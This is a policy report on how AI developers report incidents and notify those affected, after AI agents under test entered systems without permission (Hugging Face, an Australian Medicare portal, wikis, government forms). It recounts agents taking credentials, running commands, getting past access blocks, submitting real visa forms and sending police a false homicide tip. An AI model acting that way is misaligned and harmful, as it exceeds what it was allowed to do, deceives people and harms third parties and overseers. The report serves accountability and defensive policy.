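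Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August but became harder to defend after METR's findings two weeks later. No court has ruled on the question. A developer in doubt should file anyway, because the Californian report has only four items and is exempt from public records requests.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer has to know too much about an incident before it has to report it. A developer usually has to investigate to establish whether an AI agent was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about future risk. Governments ask for incident reports to learn such things, but a company that has not yet investigated can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

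### Whether the EU required a report

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, call the matter unclear. They write that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack, and link to Bastians and Herbosch's article, although that article concludes that this incident was reportable.

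The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers four outcomes. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face's platform is important to AI developers, but it is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the attack did not disrupt it irreversibly. Replacing credentials and rebuilding servers costs money, but probably doesn't amount to serious harm to property. Fundamental rights are the most likely ground for reporting. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the incident could qualify if the agents exposed Europeans' data. That depends on what was in the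 datasets they reached.

The definition alone therefore leaves the question open, but the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches in which a signatory's model was involved, and names cyberattacks as an example. The Commission's guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. Signing the code did not make its deadline law, but OpenAI relies on the code to show that it complies with Article 55, and a signatory that ignored the code would have to prove compliance another way.

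OpenAI's best counterargument would have been the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, because the company never meant to release the research model behind most of the activity. The exemption would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the activity if that model was already on sale in Europe. The exemption also fits poorly with Article 55, which requires providers to address risks from developing their models as well as from their use. The Act's preamble also calls for a report when a model's development causes a serious incident.

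Bastians and Herbosch are therefore right about the result. The code OpenAI had signed required it to report the incident, and relying on the research exemption would have been unwise. The case for a duty to report under the Act alone is weaker. If an unreleased model at Meta did the same thing without accessing anyone's personal data, Meta could plausibly argue that it did not have to report anything to the AI Office.

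### The AI Office's inquiry

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained access to three outside organisations, also handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Fischer and Presta write that the Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In Constantin's account, only the voluntary documents fell short, so the incident report itself may have been adequate.

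The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

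A company's answer to a formal request carries more risk than a voluntary document, because the Commission can fine the company for an incomplete or misleading reply. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that they could open that month or be delayed until January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this, because both incidents happened during tests.

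The planned investigations seem to be about how the companies managed the risk, and there is no sign that the Commission thinks OpenAI reported too late. Reporting promptly may still have helped OpenAI, which would otherwise probably also face questions about why it stayed silent.

### Broad or narrow triggers

Lawmakers narrowed California's definition by weakening a provision on hacking so that companies have to report an incident only when it causes physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The article also reports that they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

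A narrow reporting trigger can miss minor incidents that warn of more serious ones. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic voluntarily reported the episode to the government. None of the three state laws would have required a report, because the harm was trivial. But a model that switches from a broken practice copy to the real system could do much more harm if that system handled payments.

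Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's view of the risk, including unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that serious incidents be independently investigated. According to the brief, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

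A duty to report near misses might have its main effect inside the company. A state emergency office would probably not have known what to do with OpenAI's early warning signs. But someone at OpenAI would have had to collect them in one place to decide which ones to report, and might have noticed that there was more than one.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing so that regulators do not overlook serious reports among them, but the numbers known so far appear manageable. If ten developers each filed 80 reports a year, roughly the number of incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to California, regulators would receive about 15 a week. European data protection authorities handle hundreds of breach notices every day. The total would grow if companies also had to report every suspicious alert, so a near-miss rule needs a threshold, such as an agent getting past a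 security barrier.

The stronger argument for narrow triggers is that companies will be less open if their reports can be used against them. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count against it. In response, other developers' lawyers may advise engineers to write less down or to stop discussing near misses with competitors. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in rules that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, because such rules reward companies for skipping the assessment.

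GovAI proposes trying out a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The scheme doesn't cover crashes or criminal acts. Aviation authorities therefore get voluntary reports of mistakes as well as mandatory accident reports.

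AI regulators could combine the two approaches. A developer would have to send a short notice within days whenever its system enters someone else's computers without permission, even if it does no damage. The developer would report near misses periodically, under a safe harbour that does not cover false reports or harm to others. California already requires large developers to submit a confidential summary about every three months of the risks from using their models internally. Developers could include a list of near misses in that summary, which would avoid creating another deadline.

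Governments may tighten reporting rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for doing so (Hoefer). But at the end of November, no US federal law clearly required such reports (Fischer and Presta). If federal rules arrive, SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with them in place of its own reporting rules, provided that they are at least as strict.

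### The cost of leaving something out

Companies have suffered more from incomplete reports than from late ones. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The day after the crash, Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials. They played a video of the crash but did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA.

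Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian before the company met with regulators about the crash. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. The last point deserves some caution, since Cruise was the client. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

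Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to a California regulator, about $2.1 million in total. Losing its permits did far more damage. California suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because the state believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. The chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Competition and high costs contributed to that decision, so the incomplete reports do not explain all of it.

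Uber deliberately concealed a data breach from regulators. In November 2016, hackers told the company that they had taken data on its users and drivers, which covered 57 million people. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach a year later.

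Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

Sullivan's case is a warning to any developer already under investigation. OpenAI had open inquiries from California, Alabama and the EU by autumn 2026. A new incident can make such a company's earlier answers to investigators incomplete, even if no law requires a separate report. The legal lead should therefore check each new incident against every pending request.

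A first report that avoids Cruise's mistake can be short:

> Between [date] and [date], AI agents that we were testing entered another company's servers without permission. They took login credentials. The most serious fact we know is [fact]. We do not yet know whether they took personal data, whether they entered other systems, or why they did it. We have not yet checked [systems and dates]. This incident changes our answers to your request of [date], and we will correct them by [date]. We will update you again by [time], even if we have learned nothing new.

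Before the legal lead sends a report to the regulator, an engineer who has read the logs should write down the worst thing they know that is not in it. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew what the company's report left out.

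## Finding and notifying those affected

Victims are harder to reach than regulators, who publish an address for incident reports. The developer may have only a web address from an agent's log. The site's owner may be a small museum with no security staff and no idea that an AI company was running tests.

It takes seven steps to get from that log entry to a museum that knows what happened and what to do about it:

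| Step | What the developer has to decide | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search past activity | How far back to look, and for what | Victims or journalists find cases that the search missed |
| Identify the owner of each system | Whether to tell the site's operator, its hosting company or both | The recipient replies that the system belongs to someone else |
| Rank the cases | Which come first, and which are too minor for a notice | A stolen password waits behind hundreds of harmless page visits |
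| Find a contact | Who can act on the message | The notice sits in an inbox |
| Send a preliminary notice | How much to say before the investigation ends | The recipient has to write back to ask what to do |
| Confirm receipt | How long to wait before trying another route | Nobody at the developer can name a person who has read it |
| Send updates | When to write again, and when to close the case | The recipient learns new facts from the news |

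By late September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Its notice to the Australian government is the best documented, because the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

### The Medicare portal incident

During training in June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got into the non-public part of the portal and looked through system information and source code, still searching for the figure, according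 to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The government said the portal is separate from the systems for Medicare claims, payments and personal information, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the correspondence in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The dates below are in Australian Eastern time and come from a timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew from those documents. Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, the date in California at the time.

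| Stage | Dates | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not notice the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI has documented the intrusion but not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's email waits in an inbox | 10 September, 2.42 am, to 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35½ hours | Both |
| Services Australia checks whether the weakness is real | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
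| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia and the agencies it told |
| The government prepares its announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government |

The public therefore learned of the intrusion after 97 days. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the delay and the Australian government for most of the last 14. Even if Services Australia had read the email and phoned the Prime Minister's office within an hour, the office would have heard nearly three months late.

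OpenAI's 83-day delay involved two failures. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion because its monitoring missed it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Once it knew, OpenAI chose to wait at least another 29 days, which better monitoring would not have shortened.

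OpenAI is also partly responsible for the 35½ hours, because it chose the address. Services Australia keeps that inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public and checks it once a day. In OpenAI's defence, outsiders normally report flaws there, and the message did reach the cybersecurity team. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own model and described it as a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff spent the next working days checking whether the vulnerability was valid.

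Services Australia was also slow to follow up with OpenAI. The company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but the agency first contacted it for details on 22 September, twelve days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies on The Guardian's reporting. For most of that time, the agency was investigating without OpenAI's records of the intrusion. Some caution was reasonable, because an unexpected email from a stranger admitting that its AI had entered the agency's server could easily have been a hoax.

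OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that the people investigating the intrusion were not talking to those who dealt with the Australian government.

### The complaint and the apology

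Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce, and in November it announced plans to create a safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*.

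OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. It explained that it had held back because it wanted to give the agencies a complete account, but now thought it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

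Despite the wait, the notice was unreliable. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it published a statement that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used "credentials" in two senses. Either way, a security team that relied on the email could have left passwords unchanged for more than two weeks. Telling Services Australia on 13 August that OpenAI had not yet checked for stolen credentials would have been more useful than reassuring it four weeks later.

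### Whether the access was a hack

Albanese called the incident a hack. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) questioned the word because the portal exists to give anyone health statistics through an anonymous reporting service. When that article appeared, the government was the only source for the claim that the model wrote files to an internal server.

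OpenAI's own account has since settled most of this. The model sent instructions through the public reporting page that made the server run commands, without needing a private account or password. Security specialists call this remote code execution and treat it as one of the most serious kinds of flaw. The model also wrote files, and according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, it reportedly got past repeated access blocks. "Hack" is a fair word for that, even though the data was mostly dull and Kwon described the method as "not super-sophisticated". In October, the government was still considering whether it was a crime.

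The word fits the other three Australian sites in OpenAI's statement less well. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the model used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. The bureau's system returned configuration data and internal job logs along with the statistics. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system, and OpenAI could not tell whether the agency had meant the information to be accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to bypass access controls but failed, and they seem to have downloaded only public material.

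The developer's notice should describe what its agent did and let the recipient decide what to call it, because "hack" would exaggerate some of the four cases and "unexpected access" would hide what happened at Services Australia.

### Searching past activity

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it had started reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face incident. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the review covers activity back to November 2025 and about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. AI models do much of the reading on roughly 7,000 dedicated chips, and OpenAI puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

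That is about $3 per chip per hour, so computing could account for almost all of it, with staff time on top. A month at that rate costs about $15 million. OpenAI can afford this, but a smaller developer might not be able to. A smaller developer would do better to keep a separate record of every outside address its agents contact, which is far smaller than the full transcripts. If something goes wrong, staff can start with the addresses the agents had no reason to contact and read only the transcripts connected with them.

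Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI is looking for cases in which models accessed and changed websites, or did something with passwords, API access (which lets programs communicate with a service) or other credentials. These categories should catch most break-ins but would miss some of the harm in two other cases.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that agents it believes were OpenAI's made unapproved edits to its wikis and tried to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. A search for changed pages would find the edits, but finding the traffic would require counting requests to each site. In another case, a Claude model under test at Anthropic used a public form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. As well as changed pages, a developer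 should therefore search for forms its agents have submitted, messages they have sent and unusually heavy traffic.

A developer can search only the records it has kept. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, could not say whether customers had used its models on those systems, because of the company's "zero data retention" policy. Developers have good reasons to make such privacy promises to customers, but they should then say plainly which activity their search could not cover, as Orr did.

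Someone outside the company should check the list of those affected, since the developer has an interest in keeping it short. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of how the Hugging Face incident affected third parties.

### Identifying the owner

One intrusion can affect several parties, and each needs different information. The site's operator has to repair it. The hosting company may see the same weakness on other customers' machines. If an agent used a leaked password, the password's owner has to change it and may have no connection with the site. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to identify these credential owners as well as the companies its agents attacked, and its technical report dealt with the owners separately.

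Some site owners are hard to find. In 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The owner of a dormant site may have stopped reading its email years ago. A developer can try the site's contact page and the registration record for its web address, then the hosting company, which knows who pays the bill. If that fails, the developer can ask a national cybersecurity team, which most countries have, to pass on a message.

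The wiki incident also shows how a minor case can become embarrassing. The EU code's reporting deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and an open wiki full of unwanted posts is not clearly either. Without a legal deadline, the company could put off a decision. Constantin writes that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it in early September. The posts probably did little damage, but the silence made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide. OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on reporting such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks.

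The people described in exposed user data may also need to be notified. When OpenAI's agents reached customer datasets at Hugging Face, any people described in that data were connected to Hugging Face, the company OpenAI was talking to, only through its customers. The developer should not normally write to such people itself, because it would have to read the stolen data to find their addresses, and they would have no reason to trust the message. The site or its customer knows them and may have a legal duty to tell them. The developer should supply an exact list of the files and accounts involved, quickly enough for the site and its customer to meet their own deadlines. If the site has closed or does not respond, and the data could put someone in danger, the developer should ask the data protection authority how to proceed.

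The exposed data may also belong to the developer's own users. An agent that posts thousands of messages on a public website could include material from the prompts or files it was given. Nothing public indicates that this happened on the German wiki, but the developer should still search the text of every post for such material. If it finds any, it already knows who the affected users are and should contact them directly. It should also save a copy of the posts and then ask the site to remove them.

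### Ranking cases and setting a threshold

OpenAI says it will "err on the side of notification" when a model's activity exposes a possible security weakness, even if it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. It has also warned that a notice does not mean that a model accessed private information or compromised the recipient's system. Some of the more than 100 organisations notified may therefore not have been broken into.

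The threshold excluded the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That was reasonable based on the downloads alone, but the agents had also tried to get past the Institute's controls. Websites face automated attacks constantly, and an owner can do little with news of another failed one. But the developer knows what the agent was looking for and what it tried next, and the owner doesn't. A brief monthly summary would pass this on without alarming anyone.

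OpenAI works through its records month by month. That helps to avoid gaps, but a serious intrusion from a later month may wait while staff deal with trivial ones from an earlier month. A quick pass through all the months for signs of stolen credentials or written files, before the detailed review, would avoid this. The cases it turns up could go in the following order, based on how much worse things can get before the owner knows:

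| What the records show | Why it has this place | First contact |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a working password, left files behind or changed data that people rely on | The damage can grow every day | Phone call at once, written notice the same day |
| The agent entered a non-public system but seems to have taken and left nothing important | Others can still use the same weakness | Written notice within 24 hours |
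| The agent filled open pages with posts or sent false information through a public form | Someone has to clean up | Within a week, or at once if someone might act on the false information |
| The agent tried to get in and failed, or copied public data in bulk | The owner has little to do | Monthly summary |

The Medicare portal belongs in the top row because the model had written files and retrieved credentials. The German wiki and the false homicide tip belong in the third row, but the tip needed an immediate call because detectives might have followed it up.

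The order of notification should depend on urgency, regardless of who the victim is. A developer will be tempted to deal with governments first, since they can regulate it and summon its executives to a hearing. But a two-person business with a stolen password needs to be notified more urgently than a ministry whose public statistics an agent has copied.

### Finding someone who will read the notice

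By the end of September OpenAI had changed its approach. On 29 September it discovered that in June agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. It reviewed the case for 48 hours, then told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency responsible for cybersecurity. That is twice the 24-hour limit proposed earlier for a preliminary notice, but far shorter than 29 days. Kwon promised to notify others "promptly and directly" if the review found more cases.

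The developer should notify two recipients for each affected organisation, since either can alert the other. For a government agency, these are its security team and the national cybersecurity agency. For a company, they are its security address and a named manager, preferably reached by phone. A small organisation may have only an owner and a hosting company. The developer should list national cybersecurity agencies in advance, with phone numbers that someone answers at weekends, because looking them up during an incident wastes hours.

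The affected-party contact should record the name of a person who has read the notice and understood that an intrusion took place. An automatic reply does not count as confirmation. If nobody has answered an urgent notice after four hours, the contact should phone the affected party. If there is still no answer after 24 hours, the contact should turn to the hosting company or the national agency. A phone call to Services Australia on the morning of 10 September would have revealed that nobody had opened the email.

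### A model preliminary notice

The notice below is for an intrusion that the developer has good reason to believe happened but has not finished investigating. The developer can copy the left-hand column word for word after filling in the brackets.

| Text of the notice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Subject: Our AI system entered your server. Please act today. | The recipient sees at once that this is an intrusion. "Security vulnerability" would put the message in a queue with ordinary tips. |
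| We are [company]. To check that this message is real, find our phone number on our website and quote case [number]. | A confession from a stranger looks like fraud. The recipient can verify it without trusting a link or an attachment. |
| On [date] at [time and time zone], an AI agent that we were testing entered [system] without your permission. We are sorry. | Staff can find the same moment in their own logs. The time zone matters, as the two dates for the Medicare intrusion show. |
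| We have seen it run commands, read files in [folder] and create a file called [name]. | This line contains only what the developer has observed, in enough detail for the recipient to look for it. |
| We think it got in through [weakness], but we have not confirmed this. | The recipient gets a place to start the repair and knows that it may be the wrong one. |
| We have not finished checking whether it took passwords or personal data. Until we have, please assume that it did. | "We found no evidence" can mean that nobody has looked yet. The recipient should not have to guess which. |
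| The agent stopped at [time], and we have blocked it from reaching you. | The recipient has to know whether the intrusion is still going on. If the developer is unsure, it must say so here. |
| Please change the passwords for [accounts], keep your logs from [dates], and copy the file before you delete it. | A small organisation may not know what to do first. Keeping the logs and the file protects evidence for both sides. |
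| [Name] is responsible for your case and can send you our records and arrange technical help. Call [number] at any hour. | The recipient gets a person who knows the case, instead of a general address. |
| Please confirm that you have read this. If we have not heard from you by [time], we will phone, and then contact [hosting company or agency]. | Silence leads to a phone call, and the recipient is not surprised when the hosting company hears about it. |
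| We have also told [authority]. We will speak to you before we name you in public, unless the law prevents it. | Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. This line removes some of that worry. |
| Our next message will reach you by [time], whether or not we know more. | The recipient can plan around a fixed time and does not have to chase the developer. |

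The notice leaves out why the agent acted as it did, since the recipient can change a password without knowing that. It also leaves out any assurance about how seriously the company takes security, since this contains no useful information.

Lawyers may object to "We are sorry" or "without your permission", because a court could treat either phrase as an admission. The risk depends on the country, and the legal lead can remove the apology if necessary. "Without your permission" is harder to remove, because the museum's owner could then reasonably conclude that an AI company had visited the website in the normal way.

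The developer should send updates daily while the recipient is still making repairs, and weekly after that. A correction that changes what the recipient ought to do should go out right away, at the top of the message. If the developer wrote that no passwords were involved and then learns that its agent took one, the subject line should be "Correction: our agent did take a password", and someone should phone as well. The developer can close the case when the recipient has a final written account and no more questions, or has stopped answering after several attempts to reach them.

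### Early notice or complete facts

OpenAI's reason for waiting deserves consideration, even though the company handled the Medicare case badly. A false alarm can waste a lot of work. To confirm one flaw, Services Australia had analysts working overnight and called in its penetration testers, specialists who try to break into systems. Incomplete facts can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. And a developer with 100 cases may send notices faster than its staff can answer recipients' questions.

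A developer can weigh the risk of notifying people too late against the risk of a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the intrusion is real, *D* the damage that an early notice would prevent if it is, and *F* the harm a false alarm would do. Sending the notice now is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F* / (*D* + *F*). Suppose a stolen password that nobody changes for a month would do 20 times as much damage as a false alarm. The developer should then send the notice once it thinks *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If *D* is no greater than *F*, *p* must be above 50 per cent.

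Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why using the same waiting period for every case makes little sense. If passwords may have been stolen, even weak evidence justifies calling the people who may be affected, whereas waiting a few days does no harm if an agent has probably copied only public tables.

It also shows that further investigation is worth the time when it can change the decision to send a notice. By 12 August OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion, so it was already likely to be real. Another four weeks could add detail, but could hardly have led OpenAI to conclude that Services Australia did not need to know. The 48-hour review in New South Wales is easier to defend, because a short check can establish whether an agent really reached non-public data.

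Fast notice depends on fast detection. At the Sydney hearing, Orr said that Anthropic would have told the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip, and Philadelphia police called the two months the company had taken to detect and report it "unacceptable". Orr may have been sincere, since he was presumably counting from when the company finds a case, while the police counted from when the false tip arrived.

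## Helping those affected recover

Someone who receives a notice still has to find the files an agent left behind, change passwords and pay for the work. The developer usually has the best records of what its system did, and it can pay for help that a small victim cannot afford.

Organisations and people need different kinds of help. A company whose server an agent has entered needs technical facts, including indicators of compromise (the traces an intruder leaves, such as file names and network addresses). Such facts don't help a parent whose child has died after months of conversations with a chatbot.

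| Who needs help | What the developer can provide | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation with security staff | Log entries for its systems, indicators of compromise, a call with an engineer who has read both | It pays consultants to work out facts the developer already has |
| An organisation without security staff | The same records, and payment for a local firm to make the repair | The weakness is still there a month later |
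| A person whose data an agent exposed | One named contact, requests to websites and search engines to remove copies, protection that fits the type of data | The data reappears and the person has to start again with a new case number |
| An injured or bereaved person | A human contact, independent counselling, the relevant conversations, a way to claim money without suing | The first person to call is a defence lawyer |

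The developer should send each affected organisation the log entries about its own systems rather than the whole transcript, which may contain another victim's passwords. It should also send these entries without waiting for a request, which Services Australia took twelve days to make.

### When safety filters block the investigators

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face first tried using leading commercial AI models to help read its log of the intruder's actions. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the analysis involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

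The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. With the model's help, staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is sensible for a technology company, but a regional hospital is unlikely to have the hardware or the staff. It would depend on a security firm, which could run into the same filters.

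Developers could avoid this by approving investigators in advance. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI already gives verified defenders access to its models for security work. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by early September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The Daybreak Blue level covers common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive work. Digital Today reported that South Korean institutions in a related OpenAI scheme can use the tools immediately once authorised.

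A version for incident victims could work as follows:

1. Security firms, national cybersecurity teams and large organisations register before any incident. The developer checks who they are and confirms that a sample attack log gets past the filters.
2. When an incident happens, a registered investigator opens a case. The developer phones the victim, on a number it has found independently, to confirm that the case is real.
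3. For 14 days, named investigators can submit logs and malicious code for analysis. The filters still block requests to write new attack tools.
4. The developer's staff review suspicious use, and access ends automatically unless the victim asks for more time.

Smaller victims would get help through a registered firm, so they would not have to prove their identity in the middle of an emergency.

An attacker could steal an investigator's account or pose as a victim. The limit on new attack tools would offer only partial protection, since someone with a clear explanation of how an attack works often needs little else to repeat it. Short access periods and physical security keys would reduce the danger. An intruder could also plant text in the logs to mislead the AI model that reads them, so the model should not be able to change anything on the victim's systems.

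Confidentiality is harder to solve. A victim would have to send its evidence to an AI company, possibly the same one whose agents broke in and that the victim may later sue. A developer that caused the incident should therefore offer to pay for an independent firm or a competitor's model to do the analysis. With these precautions, the scheme seems worth the risk, because the attacker who wrote the malicious code learns little from having it analysed.

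### What Hugging Face asked for

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and published two requests on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, or transcripts, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences.

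OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in late July. OpenAI's technical report and METR's access to some of the transcripts later met part of the first request, but gave outsiders far less than a public release would have.

OpenAI had good reasons not to publish everything. The Next Web points out that the traces would show competitors how its models behave with their safeguards down. Publishing the traces could also expose credentials and unfixed weaknesses at other victims. These reasons are much weaker when a victim wants the records of what happened on its own servers, and the developer should hand those over in full.

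The $100 million is about what OpenAI would spend on 200 days of searching its old records for other victims. It would have been more a contribution to public security than compensation, and Delangue did not present it as Hugging Face's repair bill. The Next Web argued that whether OpenAI owed such a contribution depends on the cause. In its view, the whole field needs new defences if an agent escaped by itself, but OpenAI owes an apology rather than a fund if an engineer misconfigured a test. The repair bill is the same either way, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the same servers.

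### Whether credits are redress

When OpenAI apologised to Australia on 28 September, it promised the affected agencies dedicated support to understand the incident and assess its impact, according to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026). It also offered Australian governments and industry technical assistance and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund. A taskforce of local experts from outside the company was due to propose better reporting rules and security measures by the end of the year, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

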